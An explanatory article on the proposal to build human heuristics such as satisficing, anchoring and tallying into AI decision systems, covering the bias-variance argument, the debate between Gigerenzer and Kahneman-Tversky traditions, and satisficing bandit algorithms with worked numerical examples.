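# Anchoring, satisficing and other human heuristics as built-in priors for AI decision systems

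## What heuristics, biases and priors are, and why anyone would build them into a machine

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information or stops before examining every option. Someone who rents the first flat that meets their needs is using a heuristic, as is someone who estimates a used car's value by starting from the asking price and subtracting a little. Psychologists have studied such rules since the 1950s, mostly to understand people. Some psychologists and computer scientists have also proposed building them into forecasting programs, classifiers and agents that learn by trial and error. They argue that when data, time or computation are limited, a good simplifying assumption can improve predictions more than extra information would. This argument can apply to computers even though they have little of the human shortage of memory and patience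 that seems to explain why people take shortcuts.

### Two views of heuristics

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted an account of how agents with limited time, knowledge and computing power can make good decisions. He called it bounded rationality. The economic theory of his day assumed a person who knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his call for a theory that fits the capacities "actually possessed by organisms" in the environments where they live. His best-known heuristic is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard, the aspiration level, and then taking it. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) points out that Simon did not see this as a mere concession to weak minds. Chess has an optimal line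 of play, but the search for it is too long for any person or computer, so a chess program needs shortcuts as much as a chess player does.

The word "heuristic" acquired a worse reputation in the 1970s. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) compared heuristics with the way people judge distance by sharpness. Treating sharper objects as nearer is a sound rule within any one scene, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in good visibility. The paper's three heuristics are representativeness (judging whether something belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class), availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and anchoring (judging too close to a value considered first, whether or not that value is informative).

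Their experiments looked for conditions in which heuristics lead to errors. In one, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds of "engineer" should have been 5.44 times as high in the first condition, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Both answered 50 per cent even for a sketch that contained nothing relevant to either profession. In another problem, 95 students were asked which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, would record more days on which over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because the proportion of boys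 varies more in small samples. Only 21 students chose it, and 53 thought there would be no real difference. Such errors are called cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of human judgment from a stated standard such as logic, probability theory or accuracy.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, disputes the standard more than the findings. He and Brighton objected that virtually every experiment in this tradition set out to show people breaking a rule of logic or probability, and that the tradition encouraged a belief that less effort always means less accuracy. They countered with the less-is-more effect, in which a rule that uses less information predicts better than one that uses more, even when the extra information is freely available. Whether the effect appears depends on ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and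 the structure of the environment where it is used.

*Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) illustrates the idea with a parent who must let a child either swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundred children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees, but yesterday a crocodile in the river ate a neighbour's child. The river still looks much safer by the count of accidents, but no sensible parent would rely on that count. Ignoring the record would be a mistake, however, when choosing between two makes of car because a neighbour's broke down. A statistician could also reach the right answer about the river by allowing for the chance that it has changed. The heuristic is attractive because it needs no model of how rivers change.

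Gigerenzer and Brighton also complained that "availability" and "anchoring" are only labels, which matters for machines because a label can't be programmed. Their own examples are procedures. Suppose the task is to decide which of two cities is larger. A cue is a feature used to compare them, such as having a football team in the top league. Its validity is the share of correct predictions it makes when it favours one of the two, so a cue that favours one city in 50 pairs and is right in 40 has a validity of 0.8. Take-the-best checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first that favours one city, and chooses that city. Tallying counts how many cues favour each city, weighting them equally, and picks the city with more.

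The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* files Simon and Gigerenzer under "changing the normative standard" and Kahneman and Tversky under "failing to meet the standard". Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* treats the disagreement between the two camps as often more about framing than substance. That is nearly right for someone building a machine, because both camps accept that heuristics work in some settings and fail in others, and a builder can measure which setting applies. The one substantive question left is whether a heuristic is ever worth keeping when information and computation are unlimited. Evidence about how people decide is also not evidence about how a machine should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates descriptive theories from prescriptive ones for this reason, and a proposal to build a heuristic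 into a machine is prescriptive.

### Four meanings of "bias"

Much of the confusion over "biased AI" arises because "bias" has several meanings. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) distinguishes cognitive bias from inductive bias and social unfairness. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) also discusses statistical bias.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well. In the sequence 2, 4, 8, the next number is 16 if each term doubles and 14 if the gaps grow by two. Both rules fit the data, so a learner must favour one to make a prediction. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no preference beyond consistency with its examples can only repeat those examples. Waters and Honenberger add that at least one of the generalisations that fit the training data gets every new case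 wrong, so a learner needs an inductive bias, but having one does not guarantee correct predictions. A structural prior is an assumption that designers put into an algorithm's form, objective or penalty before it receives any of the task's data.

Statistical bias is the part of a method's error that stays in the same direction however often the method is repeated. Bias can also mean unjust treatment of people or groups. Waters and Honenberger cite Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club" because it had learned from years of hiring that favoured men.

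A single design decision can be biased in four senses at once. For example, a lender's software might pull each applicant's estimated risk toward the average for their postcode. This rule resembles human anchoring, is an inductive bias in the learner, consistently misestimates risk for applicants unlike their neighbours, and hurts reliable borrowers in poor districts most. It might still lower the lender's total error, so calling the software "biased" doesn't establish which of these effects is meant or whether the rule is worth using.

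### How a biased rule can predict better

The strongest ground for a deliberate bias is a piece of arithmetic that Stuart Geman and colleagues brought to machine learning in 1992. If one scores predictions by their squared error, then on average

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Here bias is the difference between the true average outcome and the average prediction a method would make if it were trained many times, each time on a fresh sample. Variance is how much its predictions would vary from one training sample to the next. Noise is the variation in the outcome itself, which no method can remove.

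Suppose a new bakery sells an average of 100 loaves a day, with a day-to-day variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 loaves). The owner does not know this average and has four days of independent records from which to forecast the fifth. The average of the four days is an unbiased forecast with a variance of 400/4 = 100. The owner could instead use the midpoint between that average and a preset guess of 90, perhaps the figure for a sister shop. These midpoint forecasts average 95, so their bias is −5 and its square is 25. Halving the weight on the data cuts the variance to a quarter, which is also 25.

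| Situation | Average of the records | Halfway to the preset guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days of records, guess of 90 | 0 + 100 + 400 = 500 | 25 + 25 + 400 = 450 |
| 4 days of records, guess of 60 | 0 + 100 + 400 = 500 | 400 + 25 + 400 = 825 |
| 100 days of records, guess of 90 | 0 + 4 + 400 = 404 | 25 + 1 + 400 = 426 |

With four days of records, the biased halfway rule is more accurate than the plain average if the guess is within about 17 loaves of the truth, and much less accurate if the guess is far off. After 100 days, the plain average has so little variance that reducing it further with the halfway rule doesn't help. Statisticians call this pull toward a preset value shrinkage, and it has the same form as anchoring.

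Less-is-more effects often have the same explanation. Tallying doesn't estimate how much each cue should count, so a fluke in a small sample cannot distort its weights. According to Waters and Honenberger, variance is the main problem when training data are scarce or noisy, or when the method is used on cases unlike those it was trained on. They caution that a badly chosen bias can add more error than it removes by reducing variance. They also note that bias helps only as a means of reducing variance, so a method with equally low variance and less bias would be better.

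The arithmetic does not cover every heuristic, either. The bakery example assumes that the true average stays constant. If customers' habits drift, old records become misleading, and a forecaster may do better to use yesterday's figure alone. That rule has high variance because it rests on one observation, but it has less bias than a long average when habits are changing. Fabi and Hagendorff merge this argument with the earlier one, even though shrinkage is a remedy for scarce data and outdated data call for forgetting old observations.

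### Three routes into a machine

A human heuristic can be a machine's whole decision rule. Gigerenzer's main example is a flu forecast that repeats last week's figure. Such a rule needs little or no training, and anyone can understand it.

A heuristic can also be built into a learner as a prior, a penalty or part of the objective. The learner still fits its data but favors certain answers, as in a spam filter by Taniguchi and colleagues that incorporates two human habits of inference. This is more forgiving than a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever the data show, because designers can set the strength of the preference and, in many such designs, enough data will override it.

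A machine can also absorb a heuristic from human data, as language models do when they reproduce human errors of judgment from the text they were trained on. Unlike the fixed rule and the built-in lean, a heuristic absorbed this way is not a design choice, and nobody has checked that it suits the task. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) makes the same distinction between agents that designers deliberately give human irrationality and agents that pick it up from their inputs.

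Fabi and Hagendorff blur this distinction somewhat. They argue that standard precautions against overfitting (fitting the noise in the training data), such as stopping training early and dropout, which randomly removes units from a neural network, are heuristics that engineers had installed without recognising them. The analogy is fair, though engineers developed these methods without help from the psychology of judgment. Their defence of shortcut learning is more doubtful. A network that classified X-ray images had come to rely on a metal token specific to one hospital, and it failed on images from another. Fabi and Hagendorff liken this to the rules animals use that rely on a single clever cue, and call it ecologically rational in its home environment. Perhaps it was, but no designer had chosen the cue or could say where it would stop working, and a deliberate heuristic is safe to use largely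 because its designer knows where it will fail.

### Who proposed building heuristics in

The idea of building human heuristics into machines is as old as AI research. Simon and Allen Newell tested their first AI program, the Logic Theorist, by having Simon's wife, children and graduate students carry out its subroutines by hand. Simon's larger plan, according to Gigerenzer, was to make computers intelligent by finding the heuristics of experts such as chess masters and stating them formally. Chess turned out to be a poor choice for this. Simon predicted in 1958 that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years, but none did until IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Its programmer Joe Hoane attributed the win to "sheer speed of calculation", although chess experts had tuned the way it evaluated positions.

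Gigerenzer argues that Simon overlooked the difference between stable and unstable problems. Complex algorithms do best where the rules are fixed and data are plentiful. Human heuristics evolved for uncertainty, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Gigerenzer uses the term "psychological AI" for the use of psychological principles to design algorithms for unstable problems. He excludes designs borrowed from brain anatomy and resemblances to human psychology that people notice only afterwards. His evidence is the flu forecast and a short scoring rule for predicting whether defendants will appear in court. He also reports that the structures that favour simple rules occur throughout the computer game Tetris, an exception because the game is perfectly well defined but too large to solve. The distinction is therefore a rough guide, and it doesn't specify how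 unstable a problem must be before a simple rule should take over.

Fabi and Hagendorff go further and propose building human cognitive biases into learning algorithms. They observe that people have to learn efficiently because they have little time, little computing power and no way to copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. Machines don't face the same pressure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on so much text that reading it aloud would take about 5,000 years. Limiting a machine's resources would not by itself make it learn like a person, so they suggest copying the biases that help people cope with their limits. They expect this to lower computing costs and make decisions more transparent, but they put the most emphasis on improving accuracy, which they support with the bias-variance argument.

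They call some of their steps speculative, offer no technical framework, and accept that heuristics would probably not help with closed classification tasks that have ample computing power and little novelty. They also pass quickly over a mismatch between their evidence and their recommendation. Most of the evidence comes from contests in which a simple rule beat a complex model, which supports using a heuristic as the whole rule. They recommend building heuristics into a learner, but could find only a couple of explicit attempts to do so.

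Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, reached a similar position from research on how people and machines work together. From roughly 200 cognitive biases, they selected 20 that seemed relevant to AI and sorted them by stage of human decision-making, from how information is presented to the final choice. Most of their questions concern people, for instance whether software could notice that an anchor has influenced a user. They also consider the algorithms themselves, and suggest that take-the-best, a preference for the status quo and equal division of resources might help a machine learn faster from less data. They use "heuristic" and "cognitive bias" interchangeably, which makes the proposal sound stranger than it is, since take-the-best is a procedure and whether it produces errors depends on where it is used.

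### The objection

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, explicitly reject Fabi and Hagendorff's proposal. They give the example of a disease that affects 10 people in 1,000, and a test that detects 8 of those 10 but also raises a false alarm in 99 of the 990 healthy people. A positive result then means about a 7 per cent chance of illness (8 in 107). A doctor who neglects the base rate, the 10 in 1,000, may think the chance is 80 per cent and order harmful treatment. Talboy and Fuller argue that relying on faulty information is "equally detrimental" whether a human or a machine does it.

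Talboy and Fuller are plainly right about this kind of case. The base rate is known and steady, the calculation is trivial for a computer, and a program that left the base rate out would be worse in every respect. The example therefore rules out any general policy of copying human biases. It does not refute the narrower claim that a particular simplification helps where data are few or conditions shift, and Fabi and Hagendorff say that heuristics are not always the way to go. Talboy and Fuller also describe the proposal as a way to speed up machine decisions, but Fabi and Hagendorff based it mainly on accuracy. Talboy and Fuller's experiments tested language models for biases absorbed from training text, which nobody had selected for any purpose. The results are a good reason to distrust absorbed biases, but they have little bearing on a penalty term that an engineer has chosen and tested.

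### Irrational behaviour that can pay

AI researchers had allowed for behaviour that looks irrational long before this dispute. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi surveyed the subject and found no agreed definition of a rational agent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes four goals. A perfectly rational agent acts at every step to maximise its expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the outcomes. A calculatively rational agent would eventually find the best action, but possibly too late. Bounded rationality is Simon's standard of finding an action that is good enough. Bounded optimality means doing as well as possible with the available computing resources.

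The survey describes departures from perfect rationality that can still be the best policy. Satisficing can be best when resources are limited, and giving up expected profit to guard against the worst case can be best when an opponent is hostile or erratic. The most familiar example in machine learning is random action. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it can learn only by trying them. If it always picks the option with the best average so far, it may settle on a poor one after an unlucky start. This increases its regret, which is the reward it loses over all its choices relative to a benchmark such as always taking the best option. Many algorithms therefore choose at random on a small share of turns.

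Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also list human irrationality, but for a narrow case, saying it can be optimal when a machine interacts with people. Fabi and Hagendorff hope for much more. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi do mention work by Chen and colleagues in which comparing options with one another, often regarded as irrational, beat direct calculation in very noisy conditions. In the same work, an agent that was simply maximising reward began making such comparisons unprompted. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also note that research on bounded rationality has stayed largely separate from AI. The case for building in human heuristics therefore has to be made one heuristic at a time, and the following ones can be built into a machine in a definite form.

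| Heuristic | What a person does | Form in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Takes the first option that meets a standard | Search that stops once an option reaches an aspiration level |
| Anchoring | Starts from a given value and adjusts too little | Estimate pulled toward a preset value |
| Tallying | Counts the cues on each side | Linear model with equal weights, or a prior that favours them |
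| Take-the-best | Decides on the most valid cue that tells the options apart | Ordered list of features that stops at the first difference |
| Recency | Trusts the latest event | Forecast equal to the last observation |
| Rounding | Uses round numbers for exact ones | Score with small whole-number weights |
| Symmetry | Takes "if A then B" to imply "if B then A" | Classifier that lets evidence for one direction count for the other |
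| Mutual exclusivity | Assumes that a thing with one name has no other | Classifier that lets evidence for one label count against the rest |
| Confirmation bias | Gives more weight to news that supports a choice already made | Larger learning step after confirming outcomes |
| Loss aversion | Minds a loss more than an equal gain | Objective that weights losses more heavily |

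## Satisficing: stopping at an option that is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed a simplified model of how people choose, in which a decision-maker sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of giving each its own value. In his example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, called the aspiration level, and takes the first offer of at least that much. According to Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), Simon named the method in 1956 by combining "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated it with a mathematical model of an animal looking for food.

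Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. One of his replies was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before the next appears. Another was that extra money may matter less as the price rises, so that rating prices only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory comes close enough to the seller's real preferences.

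Satisficing can greatly reduce the number of options to examine. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon looked only for positions that were clearly won and then checked the opponent's replies, which left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine.

### The difference from optimising with a search cost

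It is tempting to say that the house seller is really optimising, with the cost of waiting included. Suppose that offers spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000 and that each one costs the seller $200 in time and advertising. The optimal policy also has a cut-off, which is the price c at which the expected gain from one more offer equals its cost. The next offer beats c with probability (20,000 − c)/10,000, and when it does, it beats it by (20,000 − c)/2 on average. So

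(20,000 − c)² / 20,000 = 200,

which gives c = $18,000. A seller with this cut-off sees five offers on average and ends up with $18,000 after costs. A satisficer with a level of $15,000 sees two offers on average and ends up with $17,100.

Both sellers take the first offer above a threshold, but they set it differently. The optimiser has to know the range of offers and the cost of getting each one. Simon pointed out in a footnote that his procedure removes the need to estimate the cost of further information. In this example, skipping that estimate costs the satisficer $900. If the optimiser has misjudged the market and no buyer will pay more than $17,500, the cut-off of $18,000 leaves the house unsold, while the satisficer still sells. But a satisficer who had picked $18,000 would also fail to sell. How well the method works therefore depends on the aspiration level, and Simon himself asked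 how a seller could set one rationally.

### Counting only the shortfall

A house seller can see what an offer is worth. A program that picks advertisements or radio channels has to try an option many times to learn how good it is, because each reward is partly luck. It faces a bandit problem, here with T rounds of choice. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, set two ways of adding up the losses side by side:

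ordinary regret = sum over rounds of (best average − average of the chosen option)

satisficing regret = sum over rounds of max(S − average of the chosen option, 0)

Here S is the aspiration level. Suppose three options average 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and S is 0.5. Choosing the 0.6 option for a round adds 0.1 to ordinary regret and nothing to satisficing regret. Choosing the 0.3 option adds 0.4 to ordinary regret and 0.2 to satisficing regret.

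An agent seeking the best option must keep checking the others, because an option's poor record may be bad luck. After n tries, the chance of such a misleading record is roughly e^(−nD), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the reward distributions of the two options differ. An agent that wrongly rejects the best option loses some reward in every later round, so the expected loss over T rounds is about T × e^(−nD). To limit that loss, n must grow in proportion to log T. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that agents seeking the best option cannot avoid this growth. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, Reverdy and colleagues state that the agent must try an option that falls short of the best by Δ at least about (2σ²/Δ²) × log T times. With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, that is about 345 tries in 1,000 rounds and 691 in a million.

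A satisficer has less to learn, because it can stay with any option whose average remains above the threshold S. Even if a better option exists, staying is no loss by the satisficer's own measure, so it has no reason to recheck the others. It may still settle on a bad option after a lucky start, but this error is limited. If the option really averages 0.3, S is 0.5 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the running average is still above S after n tries is at most e^(−0.08n). Summed over every n, this gives an expected total of at most about 12 such mistaken choices, however long the run. The satisficer may also abandon a good option after an unlucky start, but it then resumes searching and tries the option again, and the option's average recovers. The expected number of these errors is also finite.

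Michel and colleagues used this reasoning to prove an upper bound on expected satisficing regret for a simple rule. The rule plays the option with the best average if that average reaches S, and otherwise picks at random. With two options at 0.7 and 0.3 and S at 0.5, the bound is 20.2, regardless of the number of rounds.

Reverdy and colleagues had reached bounded regret in a different way. Their agent has a second threshold, for confidence, and a round counts as a loss only if the agent is less than, say, 95 per cent sure that its choice is good enough. A confident mistake therefore adds no regret, which makes the bound easier to reach. They also argued that if the agent requires certainty, regret must grow with log T even when the agent knows S. Michel and colleagues showed that this was wrong, because the argument relied on a result about finding all the options above the level, and a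 satisficer needs only one.

An agent can do well without being certain which option is best. Reverdy and colleagues simulated four options with average rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and compared an agent that sought certainty with one that settled for 95 per cent confidence. Over 100 runs, the second agent collected almost as much reward and switched between options about half as often, which matters when switching uses a lot of resources.

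An agent with bounded satisficing regret does not necessarily earn more reward, because part of the improvement comes from no longer counting some losses. An agent that settles on the 0.6 option when a 0.7 option exists has no satisficing regret from then on, but over 10,000 rounds it gives up 1,000 units of reward. An ordinary bandit algorithm would eventually earn more. Satisficing regret is the right measure when exceeding the satisficing level has no value, but otherwise it understates the agent's losses.

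### The risk-sensitive satisficing rule

Picking at random until something passes is a wasteful way to search. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analysed a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing, or RS, that searches more cleverly. It gives each option the value

number of trials × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

and always picks the option with the highest value. Later papers replace the number of trials with the option's share of all trials. This divides every value by the same total, so the choice stays the same. The table applies the share form to three options after 100 trials.

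| Option | Trials | Estimate | Value at level 0.60 | Value at level 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 × (−0.10) = −0.040 | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 |
| B | 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 × (−0.20) = −0.020 | 0.10 × (−0.05) = −0.005 |
| C | 50 | 0.45 | 0.50 × (−0.15) = −0.075 | 0.50 × 0 = 0 |

At a level of 0.60, every option falls short, and the agent picks B, which has the lowest estimate but also the fewest trials. At 0.45, option A passes, and the agent picks it. With the same formula, the agent explores when no option is good enough and otherwise exploits.

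The count form shows when the agent switches options. Each trial changes an option's value by the reward minus the level. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the level is 0.60, a success raises the value by 0.4 and a failure lowers it by 0.6. Option B starts at −2. If its true success rate is 40 per cent, its value falls by 0.2 per trial on average, so after about ten trials it reaches A's −4 and the agent switches to A. Worse options lose value faster, so the agent leaves them sooner.

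When several options are good enough, the rule tends to favour the one tried more often. In an example from Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, one option has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another 0.6 over two. With a level of 0.3, their values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the first option despite its lower average. This is sensible if the agent only aims to stay above 0.3, but works poorly if it aims for the most reward.

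Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, showed that RS has a structural prior inside it. Adding the aspiration level to each option's value changes no choice, and the result is a weighted average:

estimate used = (1 − share of trials) × aspiration level + share of trials × average reward

This is shrinkage towards the aspiration level. At a level of 0.60, the rule treats A, B and C as if they were worth 0.56, 0.58 and 0.525. The agent presumes that an option is good enough until it has given that option enough of its trials to learn otherwise. An ordinary prior fades permanently as data on an option accumulate, but the prior in RS regains its strength whenever the agent uses its trials on other options. Shinriki and colleagues simulated two options that paid off 20 and 80 per cent of the time, with a level of 0.6, and made the agent alternate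 between them for 100 rounds before choosing freely. The agent then dropped the worse option, and its estimate of that option's value drifted back up towards 0.6, although it had forgotten none of the data.

### Two propositions and a hint

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that if at least one option's true average reward is above the aspiration level, an RS agent will, after enough rounds, always choose an option above that level. They also proved that if the level lies exactly midway between the two highest average rewards, so that only the best option is good enough, ordinary regret stays below a fixed number however many rounds are played. This follows from the drift described above, in which trying an option raises its value on average if it is the best one and lowers it otherwise.

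They acknowledge that the proof of the second proposition involves approximations, such as treating the trials as independent, so they also checked it by simulation, averaging 1,000 runs. Their formula gives a ceiling on regret of about 50 when the two options pay off 51 and 49 per cent of the time, and about 500 when they pay off 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the time. In both cases, regret stayed under the ceiling, and after a million rounds the agent was choosing the better option almost every time.

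A further simulation compared RS with three other methods on 100 options with random success rates. The first, UCB1-Tuned, is a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimates of little-tried options. The second made random choices at a steadily falling rate. The third was plain satisficing, which picks at random until it finds an option that is good enough. RS approached perfect accuracy fastest, and its regret stayed small, while the regret of UCB1-Tuned and the random-choice method kept growing with the logarithm of time.

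The result of Lai and Robbins still holds, because it applies to agents with no advance information about the rewards. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi gave the RS agent a number between the best and second-best reward, and call this a type of "cheating". They gave the random-choice method a comparable hint, the true gap between the top two options, and tuned its other setting by trial. UCB1-Tuned got no hint. The RS agent's bounded regret is mostly due to its hint. Michel and colleagues note that Sébastien Bubeck and co-authors had already shown in 2013 that an agent with this kind of information can keep its ordinary regret bounded.

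The comparison with plain satisficing is more informative because both agents had the same level. Plain satisficing built up regret quickly, so the way RS directs its search matters. Michel and colleagues proved that essentially the same plain rule has bounded satisficing regret, but the bound can be very loose. For 100 options spaced evenly from 0.01 to 1, with the level midway between the top two, their formula gives a ceiling of nearly four million, which is not a useful guarantee for an agent making 10,000 choices.

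### Later versions and what they add

Takahashi's group and others have since extended RS to more complex problems, including contextual bandits, in which the rewards depend on circumstances that the agent observes before choosing, such as which customer is visiting a website. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) estimates each option's reward as a weighted sum of such features. Its test used artificial data in which the best aspiration level was the same in every context. Most real problems are harder because the two highest rewards change with the context, so an aspiration level that separates them would have to change too.

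*Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a neural network instead. It also distinguishes ordinary regret from "subjective regret", the total by which the rewards received fall short of the aspiration level. Having a target is a practical advantage because an agent can calculate its subjective regret as it goes along, whereas ordinary regret depends on the best option's average reward, which the agent never sees.

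Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, applied the rule to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns the value of each action in each situation. They tested it on CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on a task with rewards at end points that a randomly moving agent reaches either easily or rarely. When no action meets the level, their agent aims to try each action in inverse proportion to its shortfall.

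Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy studied satisficing for agents that value earlier rewards more than later ones. Such an agent has a strong reason to settle for a good enough option, since most of the reward may have lost its value by the time a long search for the best one ends. They adapted Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, and bounded the adapted version's discounted regret. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, point out that the analysis assumes the agent knows how far its target lies below the best reward, so this method also needs advance information.

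Earlier guarantees weaken when some options fall just short of the level, and if the options form a continuous range, such as all possible prices, some can come arbitrarily close. Feng and colleagues designed an algorithm for this problem, SELECT, which works in rounds. In each round, it runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, draws one of the options that algorithm tried, and tests that option a set number of times. It then keeps choosing the option until a cautious estimate of its average (the lower end of a confidence interval) drops below the level, when a new round begins. If some option exceeds the level, satisficing regret stays bounded, and the bound depends only on how far the best option exceeds the level.

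In experiments on synthetic problems, SELECT either clearly beat or came close to the best of the alternatives, which included the ordinary learning algorithms and two methods from Michel and colleagues. In a pricing test built from real avocado sales, it beat all of them, whether or not the target was achievable. Average results hide the fact that a single run of SELECT can still go badly wrong with non-negligible probability, a weakness that a later version addresses.

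Other work studies variants of the problem. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) follows a similar pattern of learning, sampling and testing when choices also use up limited resources. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) gives each of several objectives its own threshold, and an option is satisfactory only if it meets them all. Separate thresholds avoid the need to compare unlike things on one scale, which Simon had already argued people often cannot do.

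These guarantees are strongest when the rewards don't change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, proved that one change at an unknown time is enough to make satisficing regret grow with log T again. With more changes, regret also grows in proportion to the number of stable periods. However, regret stays bounded if one option is good enough throughout and no satisfactory option ever becomes unsatisfactory.

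A satisficing agent can be slow to leave an option that has become worse. Suppose that an option has averaged 0.7 over 1,000 trials, the level is 0.5, and the option's true average then falls to 0.3. The running average takes another 1,000 trials to fall to 0.5, and until then the agent keeps choosing the option and accumulates a satisficing regret of 200. RS is just as slow, because its value for the option starts at +200 and falls by only 0.2 per trial. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* describes RS as robust to changes in the environment, and RS does eventually start searching again, but it starts late if the option has done well for a long time. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps the loss from such changes close to the theoretical minimum. Satisficing in this form therefore gives little support to Gigerenzer's claim that human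 heuristics suit unstable problems, since its best guarantee holds only in a stable environment.

### Setting the aspiration level

A made-up example shows how much the total reward depends on the level. An agent has an endless supply of options, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and trying an option once reveals its reward. The agent tries new options until one reaches the level, then repeats that option until the run ends. The table gives the expected total reward.

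| Aspiration level | 20 choices | 200 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 14.5 | 149.5 |
| 0.80 | 16.0 | 178.0 |
| 0.95 | 13.4 | 185.5 |

A level of 0.95 does worst with 20 choices, because the agent spends most of the run searching, but best with 200. So the right level depends on how long the agent can use what it finds, as well as on the options available.

If the level is above every option's estimate, an RS agent never settles on one. Each option's share of the trials approaches a value inversely proportional to its shortfall from the level. Suppose the earlier estimates of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.45 for options A, B and C are exactly right. At a level of 0.60, the agent eventually gives A 46 per cent of its trials, B 23 per cent and C 31 per cent. It then earns about 385 fewer units of reward per 10,000 rounds than it would by always choosing A, and this loss continues for as long as the agent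 runs. At a level of 1.0, the shares are 36, 30 and 33 per cent, and the agent does hardly better than it would by choosing at random.

Shinriki and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulation runs with eight options, drawing new random success rates for each run. RS had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, another satisficing method from Michel and colleagues, when the level was midway between the two best rewards. The regret of RS grew linearly when the level was 1.0.

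They also tested a way of lowering the level as evidence comes in. The agent compares each rival with the current leader, the option with the best average so far. For a rival with n trials, it computes a weight w = e^(−nD), where D is the divergence between the rival's record and the leader's. The weight is near 1 while the evidence against the rival is thin and near 0 once it is strong. Each rival then suggests a level of

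leader's average + w/(1 − w) × (leader's average − rival's average),

and the agent adopts the highest suggestion, unless that exceeds the level it started with. With A, B and C after 100 trials and a starting level of 1.0, the method lowers the level only to about 0.95, and the agent goes on to try B. If the estimates are still the same after 1,000 trials in the same proportions, the level falls to about 0.515, just above A's average, and the agent chooses A. In the simulations that started at 1.0, this adjustment gave lower regret than SAT-UCB+ as well as lower regret than a fixed level.

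Shinriki and colleagues tested the adjustment only on rewards of 1 or 0 in unchanging environments, and they have no proof that it is optimal. It also never raises the level above its starting value, so it can't help an agent whose level starts too low. That error is harder to notice than starting too high, because the agent sees only success rather than failure in every round.

SAT-UCB, the main algorithm of Michel and colleagues, plays any option whose average passes the level. If none does, it picks at random among those that could still plausibly pass. If no such options remain, it stops satisficing and switches to a standard search for the best option. Its satisficing regret is bounded when the level is within reach, and otherwise its ordinary regret grows only with log T. SELECT has similar protection, because its ordinary learning algorithm keeps its usual guarantee when nothing passes.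 A target that is too high therefore does limited harm, which is the strongest argument for choosing such algorithms over plain RS when the designer is unsure of the level.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest another approach, which is to run several agents at once with different aspiration levels. If the agent aiming for 0.6 succeeds and the one aiming for 0.7 fails, the best reward probably lies in between, and a new set of agents can narrow the range. This could also reveal a level that is too low, but it requires much more experimentation. The system is then searching for the best option again, which removes most of the saving that motivated satisficing.

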